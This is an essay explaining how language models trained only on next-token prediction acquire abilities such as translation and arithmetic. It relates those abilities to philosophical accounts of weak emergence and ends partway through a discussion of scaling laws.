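# Weak emergence of unplanned capabilities in systems trained on narrow objectives

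## What it means to train a system on a narrow objective

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text. The American company OpenAI introduced it in February 2019. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), states that GPT-2 was trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. OpenAI did not train it specifically to translate or answer questions, but it could do a little of both.

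In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe how they tested their language model on translation. They gave it some English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, then a new English sentence and an equals sign, and let it continue the text. Its French scored 5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. That is slightly worse than replacing the words one by one using a bilingual word list. From French into English it scored 11.5, ahead of several systems that other researchers had built for translation, but far behind the 33.5 of the best system that learned without paired texts. Even these results surprised the team, because they had removed non-English pages before training. When they searched the 40 gigabytes of training text, they found about 10 megabytes of French, some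 of it in English pages that quoted a French phrase and then explained it.

GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions. (Radford tried 100 of the same questions and got 17 right, or 14 under strict marking.) GPT-2 also wrote rough summaries when the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article, but these were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

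The performances were poor, but they are an early example of an unplanned capability, or by-product, meaning an ability that a trained system has although its designers did not aim for it in that training. Language models have since come to play chess, write programs and do mathematics, none of which is specified in the objective of next-word prediction. Philosophers call a property weakly emergent when it follows from simple underlying rules but nobody could easily have foreseen it from them. It is not obvious whether the by-products of training fit that description. A more practical question is whether people who have seen several such abilities appear can better foresee the next one.

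### Parameters, loss and prompting

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. Before training, they are random, so the output is noise.

Training changes the parameters in small steps. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (A token is a word or a piece of a word; GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them.) A formula compares these probabilities with the actual next token and produces a number called the loss, which is large when the prediction was bad. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for each parameter, whether increasing or decreasing it slightly would reduce the loss. Training moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats the process with the next stretch of text.

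For next-token prediction, the loss on one token depends only on p, the probability that the network gave to the true next token:

loss = −log₂ p

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Italy is" and the next token is "Rome". If the network gives "Rome" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1 bit. At 0.9 the loss is about 0.15 bits, and at 0.01 it is 6.6 bits, so a confident mistake adds far more loss than mild doubt. A network that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 15.6 bits on every token, which is roughly where an untrained network starts. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9 have a total loss of 1.15 bits, which is also −log₂ of 0.45, the probability of the pair.

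Training lowers the average of this quantity over the whole body of text. Many papers write the same objective as something to maximise. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, has the network maximise the expected sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and the bar means "given". Changing the sign gives the loss again, apart from the choice of unit. The objective is narrow in the sense that its formula doesn't mention French or chess.

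Training a system on a narrow objective also means that nobody programs its abilities directly. In an explainer on emergence, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that programmers specify how a network should learn from data but never enter rules such as "the verb 'bring' requires an object". CSET therefore describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed".

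Researchers usually discover an unplanned capability by prompting, which means giving the trained model a text to continue, worded so that a good continuation does the task. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Stanford HAI, 2022), by Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani, gives the example of asking for a Swahili translation by typing "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is" and letting the model finish the sentence.

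In 2020, OpenAI relied heavily on prompting with GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2 with 175 billion parameters and the same training objective. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), with one worked example ("one-shot"), and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100 and people score about 89. GPT-3 scored 81.5 from the instruction alone and 85.0 with several examples, but it did badly on some other reading tests. Brown and colleagues left open whether a prompted model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

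An ability can go unnoticed in a model until somebody tries the right words. GPT-2's summaries scored 6.4 points lower on the researchers' combined measure without the "TL;DR:" hint, and someone who had tested the model only without it would have concluded that GPT-2 could hardly summarise.

### What happens after pretraining

The first and biggest stage of training, called pretraining, trains a model to predict the next token across a large body of text. The resulting base model is awkward to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages, explains that someone who types "What is the capital of Italy?" may get more quiz questions back, because quiz questions tend to come one after another in the training text.

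Developers therefore follow with post-training, which teaches the model to behave in ways they have chosen. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. The loss is still a next-token loss, but it counts only the response tokens. Preference tuning may come next. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and training makes the kind they preferred more likely.

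In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model learns from its own attempts. In each round, it produces an answer or carries out a series of actions, something scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. According to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), the score can come from human preferences, another AI system, or an outcome that a program can check, such as whether software passes its tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls training on checkable outcomes the current "method of choice" for reasoning.

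Today's leading models go through all of these stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, mentions work on pretraining data, post-training and reinforcement learning, and states that OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for a somewhat older model, lists a broad pretraining dataset, followed by instruction, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data.

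If a company rewards a model for passing software tests, the model's programming skill is not a by-product, whatever the pretraining objective was. Cleaner evidence of by-products comes from base models, older systems like GPT-2, and abilities that no stage of training aimed at.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that it is wrong to call language models "just" next-token predictors, because post-training optimises them to answer questions and give advice. They compare the models to Play-Doh, which was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, and the makers then turned it into a toy by adding colours and moulds. In their view, this gave Play-Doh a new function. WD-40, a spray for driving water out of machine parts, is also a good lubricant, but there is little sign that the company ever reworked the basic product to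 lubricate better. The three philosophers therefore say that it has gained new users but no new function.

That seems right about post-trained models, but the same test gives the opposite result for a base model. Like the lubrication, GPT-2's French was something the product could do although nobody had tuned it for that. The philosophers' second argument, which does not rest on post-training, is that a model can write sensible paragraphs only because it has learned connections among many tokens, and "it predicts the next token" leaves those connections out of the explanation. An ability can also start as a by-product and, once people find it useful, become a target from the next model on.

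### Narrow objective, broad data

Grzankowski and colleagues also imagine two systems that work by next-token prediction, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The first can name the pitchers of the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg. Since both systems have the same objective, the difference in what they can do must come from their training data.

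Large language models are trained on broad data even though their objective is narrow. Most language models before GPT-2 had trained on a single kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. Radford and colleagues suspected that training on one task in one domain was a major reason why the AI systems of the day were "narrow experts", so they looked for more varied text. They collected the pages behind 45 million links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and other users had voted up, without deciding in advance which tasks the text should serve. After cleaning, this came to about 8 million documents. OpenAI wrote that the diversity of the data makes the simple goal contain "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks". English pages that quoted and explained French were among these demonstrations.

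The training data have since grown enormously. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in many languages, including web pages, reference works, scientific papers, legal and government documents, and source code. The chip maker NVIDIA trained a Nemotron model that is small by current standards on more than 20 trillion tokens in English, 19 other human languages and 43 programming languages. Training improves a single number, but it does so on text that covers nearly everything people write about.

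Developers also broaden the training data deliberately. OpenAI uses other models to generate examples of reasoning, coding and instruction following, including in areas where real examples are scarce, and has hired professionals to produce samples of their work. NVIDIA mixes a small share of question-and-answer material into its pretraining data. A developer can thus target an ability by choosing the text, while the objective remains −log₂ p. To tell whether an ability was planned, one has to examine the data as well as the objective, but companies describe their data only in outline.

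### Three questions in the word "emergent"

People often call abilities like GPT-2's French "emergent", a word that tends to conflate whether the designers planned the ability, whether it appeared suddenly as models got bigger, and whether anyone could have predicted it.

The definitions of emergence in use do not distinguish unplanned abilities from sudden or unpredictable ones. CSET traces an older sense to the study of complex systems, where behaviour is emergent if it is hard to work out from the parts. Every ability of a neural network meets that standard, so the label is true but not very informative. Wei and Bommasani, in the Stanford HAI article, use a definition now common for language models, in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. This definition does not refer to the designers' intentions, and CSET notes that it does not mention suddenness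 or unpredictability either, although the research paper behind it relies on both.

GPT-2's ability in French was planned only in a very general way. The team had speculated that a large enough model would start to learn tasks from examples in ordinary text, and they built the dataset to make this possible, so they did want it to learn tasks of some kind. They did not plan for it to learn French in particular, since they had tried to filter French out of the dataset.

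It is easier to judge whether capabilities appeared suddenly. Radford and colleagues trained four models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and report that performance across tasks rose gradually. The rise was log-linear, meaning that multiplying the size by the same factor brought a roughly equal gain each time. GPT-3's improvement looked more abrupt to outside observers. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, described "surprising behavior" that GPT-2 had mostly lacked. But Brown and colleagues, who also trained smaller versions of GPT-3 from 125 million parameters upwards, found relatively smooth improvement on most tasks. Comparing only two models of very different sizes makes even gradual improvement look like a jump.

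OpenAI predicted the general trend but not every specific ability. In 2019 it said it expected scores on such tasks to rise further with more computing power and data, and the CoQA results a year later confirmed this. It had not expected its model's ability with French.

An ability can therefore be largely unplanned, emerge gradually, and be partly foreseen. A company could also train hard for a skill and then see it appear suddenly in a model where nobody expected it yet. Later sections treat planning, suddenness, and predictability separately because each requires different evidence. The evidence for planning is what the developers aimed at and what they put in the data. Judging suddenness requires scores from a series of model sizes. Predictability is the hardest to establish afterwards because it requires a forecast written down before the test.

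## What weak emergence is, and when a trained ability counts as a case of it

GPT-2's French was weakly emergent under some definitions in use but not others. These definitions all start from the idea that emergent things come from simpler parts and yet seem to be independent of them. A tornado, for example, consists only of air and water molecules but holds together and travels as one object.

One way to explain the independence is to suppose that the whole has powers of its own, which act on the parts but don't come from them. In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Bedau (1997) called this strong emergence and found it "uncomfortably like magic". He also complained that its defenders kept citing the same two scientists, mostly in papers about 25 years old. He wanted a notion that scientists could use, and he based it on computer simulation.

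### Properties that only simulation can derive

Bedau defines weak emergence for a system made of small parts. The states of the parts are the system's microstates. A macrostate is a property of the whole that consists entirely of microstates, usually by summarising them, as traffic density summarises the positions of the cars. The microdynamic is the rule by which the microstates change from one moment to the next. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that later enters or leaves the system and, if the rule involves chance, the outcome of each chance event. A macrostate is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulation.

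Simulating a system means applying its rule step by step from the starting state and observing the result. We can predict many systems without doing this. For example, a formula gives the distance a stone has fallen after any number of seconds, without calculating the seconds in between. Weakly emergent properties have no such shortcut, so predicting them takes more work the further ahead we look.

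The standard example of weak emergence is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. Its whole microdynamic consists of two rules applied to every cell at each step. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

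Some patterns are easy to work out. In a block of two by two living cells, each cell has three living neighbours, so all four survive. No dead cell around the block has more than two, so none comes alive, and the block never changes. A glider is a pattern of five living cells that returns to its original shape after four steps, one cell further along the diagonal:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
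.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

Since the shape repeats, the glider goes on like this forever unless it meets something.

The R pentomino also has five living cells, arranged roughly like the letter R, but it throws off gliders and debris without seeming to repeat. Some patterns in Life grow forever, such as glider guns, which send out a new glider at regular intervals. The only known way to tell whether the R pentomino does is to run it. It settles into a stable state after 1,103 steps, within an area of 51 by 109 cells. Because there is no known short cut to this result, Bedau counts the limit on its growth as weakly emergent. He has no proof that a short cut is impossible, but he thinks experience with such patterns is good evidence that it is. A related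 result has been proved for Life as a whole. Conway showed that Life patterns can form a universal computer, so no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

In a later paper, Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, compared Life with other rules on the same grid:

| Rule | A dead cell comes alive if | A living cell survives | What happens |
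|---|---|---|---|
| All Life | always | always | Every cell is alive after one step |
| Spreading Life | at least one neighbour is alive | always | Life spreads outwards in growing squares |
| Game of Life | exactly three neighbours are alive | with two or three living neighbours | There is no typical outcome |
| 3-3 Life | exactly three neighbours are alive | with exactly three living neighbours | Everything soon shrinks to a few still or blinking patterns |
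| 2-2 Life | exactly two neighbours are alive | with exactly two living neighbours | A chaotic "slime" spreads from almost any start |

All Life and Spreading Life have no weakly emergent properties, because anyone can see from the rule what will happen. The other three have them. In 2-2 Life, you can be confident of getting slime, but you have to go through all 500 steps to find out exactly which cells will be alive at step 500.

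That confidence comes from having watched many runs. Bedau stressed that people can discover laws about weakly emergent properties this way. Suppose a starting pattern is called G if, within 100 steps, it produces a glider that lasts for at least 12. For most patterns, nobody can tell whether they are G without running them. But someone who runs many random fields can measure the fraction k that are G and state the law prob(X is G) = k, where X is any random field. This law isn't a derivation, because it rests on past observation and does not follow with certainty from the rule. So a property can be weakly emergent and still be predictable in practice.

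The same holds for systems that adapt, which are closer to a neural network in training. In a computer model by Norman Packard, artificial creatures search a grid for food. Their genes determine how they react to their surroundings and mutate when they reproduce. Bedau and a colleague gave each creature an extra gene that set its own mutation rate. Over tens of thousands of steps, natural selection lowered the rates to between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the border between a gene pool that hardly changes and one in constant turmoil. When the researchers scrambled every creature's behavioural genes, the rates rose and later fell back. Bedau counts this pattern as weakly emergent, although earlier runs with fixed mutation rates had led the researchers to expect it.

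### Unexpected properties and the designer's goals

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, distinguishes strong from weak emergence differently. He calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if those truths are unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. Gliders are only weakly emergent on this view. Few people who had read only the rule of Life would expect them, but anyone can deduce them with some calculation.

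Chalmers treats the glider as a model example of weak emergence, but for Bedau a lone glider is one of the easy cases, because working through four steps is enough to know its whole future. Difficulty of derivation and unexpectedness often go together, but they are different things.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. The abilities of a language model give no reason to add another. A computer produces each output by arithmetic on the parameters and the prompt, so anyone with enough time and a record of any random choices could deduce that GPT-2 will continue a given text in French. The dispute is over whether such abilities are weakly emergent.

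An earlier piece, *Thoughts on emergence* (Chalmers, 1990), bears more directly on by-products. Chalmers, then a graduate student, tried out six definitions of emergence on an internet discussion group. He rejected "inexplicable" properties as too mysterious, and properties that no single part has as too common, since even a filing cabinet has some. Defining emergent properties as deducible but not reducible seemed closer, though "reducible" is about as unclear as "emergent". He then considered interesting consequences that are hard to foresee, but this still included too much. For example, the computations of a COBOL program may be hard to see in the circuits, but a programmer has put all the complexity there by hand. He liked the idea that emergence happens when simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce complex and interesting functions, as in the Game of Life and neural networks.

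One of Chalmers's examples did not fit the definition of emergence as complexity from simplicity. A computer's operating system became overloaded whenever it had around 35 users. Its design was complicated, but nobody had put the number 35 into it. To cover such cases, Chalmers proposed a sixth definition, under which a property of a designed system is emergent if it is interesting and was "not included in the goals of the designer". He was happiest combining the last two definitions, with complexity from simplicity as the core case and the sixth definition as the more general one.

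Evolution has no designer, but people often talk as if it did. Chalmers noticed that whether human intelligence counts as emergent then depends on which goal they have in mind. If the goal is to get genes to replicate, or to get organisms to survive and reproduce, intelligence is emergent because the goal doesn't include it. If the goal is to produce organisms with certain traits, such as strength, speed and intelligence, then intelligence is not emergent, because it is part of the goal. Chalmers regarded all three readings as legitimate, since the purpose lies in how people look at evolution and not in evolution itself.

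### A test based on surprise

Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in computers and robots, used to call so many of their results emergent that Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test for the label. It has three conditions:

- **Design.** The designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in a language L1.
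- **Observation.** An observer who knows the design fully describes the behaviour of the whole running system, in a language L2.
- **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are different, and the observer can't easily see how the interactions in L1 cause the behaviour in L2, and so feels surprise.

Because people are easily surprised, the test is whether the surprise lasts after the observer has thought about the design. Simulated wasps that place bricks according to a table of local rules pass, because their nests look strikingly like real ones. A robot that avoids obstacles and seeks walls fails, because anyone who knows those two behaviours can work out that it will follow walls. The hardest case to classify is a simulated flock of birds, in which each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to them. The flock parts around an obstacle and then rejoins. Ronald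 and colleagues judged that it had been a clear case of emergence when it first appeared in 1987, but suggested that it might no longer pass because the technique had become routine in computer graphics.

Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, later applied the test to neural networks that classify patterns, such as handwritten characters. L1 describes the artificial neurons, their connections and the weights, which set the strength of each connection. L2 describes the class the network assigns to each input. The networks pass because an observer who knows all the weights still can't fully explain how the network classifies patterns that weren't in its training data.

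Ronald and Sipper illustrate the gap with an imaginary face scanner that recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory and 2.3% at the entrance to city hall. The engineer discovers that the lighting caused the failure but doesn't know which weights are at fault, and can only train the network again. Such a failure is a nasty surprise. Engineers hope instead for what Ronald and Sipper call "unsurprising surprise", meaning that they expect the network to work and it does, although they still can't fully explain how. Treating the weights as part of the design is a little odd, though, because the designer chooses the arrangement of the neurons and the training procedure, but training sets the weights. Much of the surprise comes from that.

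### Whether weak emergence is only a limit on knowledge

The surprise test depends on the observer, and Chalmers also called emergence "a psychological property". Bedau meant his definition to be objective. It concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a short cut for deriving the R pentomino's limited growth, that would show the growth had never been weakly emergent. Speed doesn't matter either, because even a calculator so fast that it seemed to answer at once would have to go through every step.

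Some critics think emergence requires more than Bedau's account does. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) holds that a metaphysically emergent thing must depend materially on its parts at any given moment, but must also be distinct from them and have effects of its own. On Bedau's account, a glider is nothing more than its cells and has no powers beyond theirs. Needing a simulation to predict something seems to be a fact about prediction, so Wilson considers Bedau's emergence merely epistemic, meaning that it concerns knowledge and not the world.

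In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) responds to three arguments that weak emergence exists only in the mind: that real emergence would require the whole to have irreducible powers over its parts, that people call things emergent only because they don't know a simpler explanation, and that an explanation is complex only by human standards. He replies that weak emergence involves a distinctive, complex pattern in the network of causes, which exists in nature independently of anyone's mind.

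Bedau had partly conceded the point in the earlier paper, where he compared two streams of six gliders. One comes by accident from a messy pattern, and the only explanation for it is the history of the individual cells. Bedau wrote that this emergence is merely epistemological. The other stream comes from a glider gun. Its explanation also covers what would have happened with different cells, because any gun of that type would have produced the same stream. In the same way, a transit strike that fills the roads makes everyone late for work, whichever cars are in the jam. Bedau called this second kind robust weak emergence and argued that it reveals a real structure at the larger scale.

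Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, defends the metaphysical reading but thinks Bedau's definition is too broad. A patternless scatter of living cells may also be impossible to derive without simulation, and nobody would want to call it emergent. Berenstain therefore also requires the macrostate to be algorithmically compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of every cell's state. A 12-by-12 grid with 28 black cells meets this condition, because "white except for these 28" is shorter than a list of all 144, but a completely random grid does not. Berenstain argues that compressibility is objective, so weakly emergent patterns are real features of the world that people can also use to make predictions.

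The extra condition captures something important about gliders, but it may exclude less than intended. "Start with an R pentomino and run Life for 900 steps" is a very short description of a messy scatter of cells. Any state that a simple rule produces from a simple start is compressible in this sense, however disordered it looks. To exclude disordered states like this one, the condition would also need to limit how much computation it takes to get from the description to the state.

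Bedau accepted that weak emergence has no sharp boundary. Some properties can be derived by a short cut in principle but not in practice, and others would take an infinite simulation. Paul Hovda proposed treating weak emergence as a matter of degree, defined by the amount of simulation needed to derive a fact. Bedau called this the most precise measure he knew. In the Game of Life, the permanence of a two-by-two block is at the bottom of this scale, and the fate of the R pentomino is much higher.

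Someone trying to predict what an AI system will be able to do needs to know whether there is a short cut to the answer. This matters more than the metaphysical question of whether the ability is something over and above the arithmetic, because settling that question would not create a short cut where none exists.

### A training run and a finished network

Chalmers distinguished emergence over time from emergence across levels that exist at the same time. A neural network can show both, and Bedau's definition applies to each separately.

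During training, the parts are the parameters, and the microdynamic is the procedure that adjusts them to lower the loss. The external conditions are the random starting parameters, the training text and its order, and any other chance events. The macrostate might be that the network can now translate French into English with a BLEU score of 11.5. Nobody knows a general way to derive such a fact from the starting parameters and the text without running the training.

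A trained network's parameters are fixed. The changing parts are the numbers it calculates between receiving a prompt and producing the next token, and the external condition is the prompt. Even people who have all of GPT-2's parameters generally find out whether it can answer a question by asking it. A test score is therefore much like Bedau's law about gliders, in that GPT-2's 4.1% on factual questions estimates k for questions of that kind.

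The difference matters because the two cases require very different amounts of simulation. A developer can find out how a finished model will respond to a prompt by running it once, but would have to train a planned model to find out what it will be able to do, and the developer wanted to know that before deciding whether to build it. People who worry about unforeseen abilities usually have the training run in mind, though a finished network can also surprise its users. GPT-2, for example, could summarize a text when "TL;DR:" was added to the end, which users might not have known until they tried it.

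On Bedau's definition, nearly every learned ability is weakly emergent, whether or not anyone wanted it. Suppose a company trains a network to read handwritten postcodes, and it learns to do so. The ability is intended and surprises nobody, but nobody could have derived the network's exact accuracy without training and testing it. Only a few facts about networks fail the definition. For example, GPT-2's design directly implies that it can never produce a token outside its vocabulary, and one line of arithmetic gives the loss of a network that spreads its probability evenly over that vocabulary. The breadth of the definition would not bother Bedau, who called weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception" and thought that a knife's ability to slice bread might be weakly emergent from its molecules.

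GPT-2's French was weakly emergent in this sense, but it may still have been predictable. A researcher can test a series of small models and extend the trend to a larger one. That forecast relies on an observed law, as does the expectation that 2-2 Life will produce slime, and it may be good even though no derivation exists.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes the fullest case for applying Bedau's idea to language models. The word "simulation" is a little misleading, since training a network doesn't imitate anything, and Havlík prefers to say that the only way to learn what abilities a network will acquire is to make them occur. He notes that neural networks are nonlinear, which means roughly that a change's effect is not proportional to its size. In one experiment he cites, changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion made as much difference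 as choosing all the starting weights afresh. He compares this sensitivity to the weather's. Other writers define emergent abilities as those that a model was not explicitly trained for, that it learned from its pretraining data, or that appear suddenly and unpredictably. Havlík regards these as accompanying features of one process, in which many simple units together produce what none could alone.

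That is a good argument that trained abilities are weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, but a weaker one that they are unpredictable. A tiny change to the starting state of 2-2 Life also changes which cells are alive later on, but slime still forms. Havlík himself reports that the performance of language models on their training objective follows smooth curves as developers increase model size, data and computing power, over more than six orders of magnitude. Some results of training may therefore be quite regular even if the exact weights are impossible to foresee. Experiments have to determine whether particular abilities are that regular.

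### Whose goal counts

The sixth definition in Chalmers's note gives a narrower result, but only once someone has decided whose goal counts. If the goal is to lower the loss, then translation, chess and programming are all emergent in a language model, because the loss formula, −log₂ p, includes none of them. Intelligence is emergent in the same way if the goal of evolution is to replicate genes. Under the goal of lowering the loss, programming is emergent even when a developer has filled the training text with computer code in the hope of getting a good programmer.

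If the goal is what the laboratory was trying to achieve, that model's programming ability is not emergent, just as intelligence is not emergent if the goal of evolution is to produce intelligent organisms. Reinforcement learning on software tests aligns the laboratory's goal with the training objective, because the training objective is then a measure of programming skill.

The laboratory's goals are a better guide to what was planned than the loss function, which is only a tool that people choose for their own purposes. But those goals can be vague. Radford's team wanted GPT-2 to learn tasks of some kind from ordinary text, and a company might say that it wants a model that can do everything. If such broad goals counted as plans, no ability could be unplanned. Chalmers had already noticed that people design neural networks only at a low level and hope that complex abilities will emerge.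 It seems reasonable to call an ability planned only if the developers had it specifically in mind and chose data, rewards or tests for it. By that standard GPT-2's French was clearly unplanned, since the team had tried to remove French text from the training data.

Once developers aim for an ability, it is planned in the models they train from then on but remains unplanned in earlier ones. GPT-2 picked up French as a by-product of its training, whereas NVIDIA deliberately trained its Nemotron model in many languages. The two networks could still handle a foreign language in the same way.

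Surprise is different because it can fade while the system stays the same. The simulated flock stopped counting as emergent once its audience got used to it. A planned ability can also be surprising. The flock's programmer was trying to make a flock, and people still marvelled at it. In 2019, GPT-2's ability to translate French passed Ronald and colleagues' test, at least at first. Its developers knew the design and could not see why a model trained on filtered English text should translate French. Some of the surprise must have faded when they found French in the data, which made it much easier to see how the design led to the behaviour.

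Ronald and colleagues mention a variant in which researchers write down what they expect before they run the system. Without such a record, it is hard to tell an ability that nobody could have foreseen from one that nobody had thought about.

### The demand for compact internal descriptions

Some complex systems researchers argue for a stricter definition of emergence. According to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, emergence requires a new, more compact description of the system that predicts its behaviour while leaving out most of the detail. It is not enough that an ability surprises people, that nobody trained for it, or that large models have it and small ones lack it.

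Their model case is a fluid. One could describe water by the position and momentum of every molecule, but engineers use a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass, and predict the flow from those. The bulk description works because most of the molecular detail makes no difference to it. For a neural network, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that explain how it performs a task, so that one could ignore the individual weights. Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence, of which at least some should be present:

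- a new internal organisation that appears as the system grows
- a rapid change of state, like the freezing of water
- compressed internal representations that the system actually uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- the use of what the system learned on one task to solve others

Krakauer and colleagues also separate two routes to complex behaviour. In what they call knowledge-out emergence, many simple components produce something complex by themselves. For example, quartz generates electricity under pressure, though nobody designed or trained its silicon and oxygen atoms to do that. In knowledge-in emergence, the complexity comes largely from the environment, as it does with brains, economies and language models. Krakauer and colleagues are more suspicious of claims of emergence in this second case. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually,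 using an enormous amount of human text. If that text has in effect "programmed" a behaviour into the network, they would hardly call the behaviour emergent, and the more knowledge about the world the text contains, the weaker the claim of emergence becomes.

This seriously challenges the idea that a language model gains complex abilities from a simple objective alone. The objective is simple, but the external conditions include trillions of words by people who could already translate, program and play chess. Chalmers's favoured definition, in which simple mechanisms combined in simple ways produce complex functions, fits a neural network only if one ignores the training text. GPT-2's ability in French is less surprising given the French in its training data.

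Krakauer and colleagues do not rule out emergence in language models, but they find the evidence incomplete. They think the best candidates are cases where researchers have found an internal model of what the data describe. One is Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which appears to keep track of the board. They doubt even this case, because a later study found that the supposed model of the board might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and because they see only weak evidence that the network relies on it.

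By their standard, nobody can tell from GPT-2's answers whether its French was emergent. A network that translates with thousands of memorised phrases could get the same score on a short test as one that uses a compact grammar. Telling them apart would require examining their internals. This makes their definition harder to apply than the others, but it also connects emergence to a practical benefit, since a network with a compact grammar should cope better with sentences unlike any in its training data.

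Havlík is much less interested in finding such mechanisms. He doubts that even a detailed account of every neuron would let anyone deduce what the whole network can do, and he calls this gap emergence. Suppose researchers found a compact mechanism inside a network and could use it to work out the network's translations without running the whole network. Krakauer and colleagues would treat this as strong evidence that the ability was emergent, but Bedau would consider the mechanism a short cut, so the finished network's translations would no longer count as weakly emergent.

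## Why one narrow objective can produce many abilities

Training built whatever machinery GPT-2 used to translate French, whether a compact grammar or a stock of memorised phrases, because it helped to predict the next token. Many tokens need very little machinery. To predict "much" after "thank you very", a network only needs to have been trained on the phrase. Other tokens depend on something that somebody had to work out. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that begins "2534 + 7261 =". The answer is 9795, which can't be predicted from common patterns in English. A table of answers would need 81 million entries to cover every pair of four-digit numbers, whereas one procedure for addition covers them all.

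Training can produce such a procedure even though nobody specified it. Suppose the network gives the correct answer, 9795, a low probability. (Real models may split the number into several tokens, but that makes no difference here.) The loss on that token is high, and backpropagation calculates which changes to the parameters would lower it. Some of those changes only help the network memorise this answer, while others improve a calculation that many sums share, such as adding the last digits of two numbers. When 1203 + 4415 appears later in the training text, it further improves the shared calculation but doesn't reinforce the memorised answer. After training on enough sums, the network can answer some that never appeared in the text.

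Understanding a sentence can lower the loss in the same way. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to mean either group, but a reader knows that councilmen dislike violence and that demonstrations can turn violent. If the text that follows depends on who was afraid, a model that is split evenly between the two groups has a loss of 1 bit, while a human reader would have almost none. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so learning to resolve them lowers the loss in many places.

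### Why a tiny saving is enough

Addition comes up much less often than pronouns. Take an invented case in which one token in a million depends on it, and learning to add raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.99:

saving on one such token = log₂(0.99 / 0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits

average saving = 3.3 / 1,000,000 = 0.0000033 bits per token

That reduction would be too small to notice on a graph of the loss. But 10 trillion tokens of training text would contain 10 million of these cases, so the total reduction would be 33 million bits.

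Training updates the parameters after each batch of text. If a batch has 4 million tokens, about four of them depend on addition. Their effect on the parameters is tiny, but it points in roughly the same direction every time, while the effects of unrelated text on the same parameters largely cancel out. Over a million batches, a steady push adds up to a million times its original size, while random pushes typically add up to only about a thousand times theirs. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) derive the speed of learning from the mathematics of training. They also assume that examples that need a skill reinforce one another in proportion to how common they are, and that other examples contribute no systematic progress. Real text is surely messier, since some skills compete for the same parameters.

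The same calculation explains why networks learn rare skills late. A grammar rule that matters for one token in a hundred gets 10,000 times as many examples as addition does in the invented case, so the network will usually learn the rule long before it learns to add.

It may still seem odd that small improvements in loss go with large improvements in ability. Arora and Goyal explain this using the scaling law for Chinchilla, a family of language models from DeepMind. With N parameters and D training tokens, the average loss is

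L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

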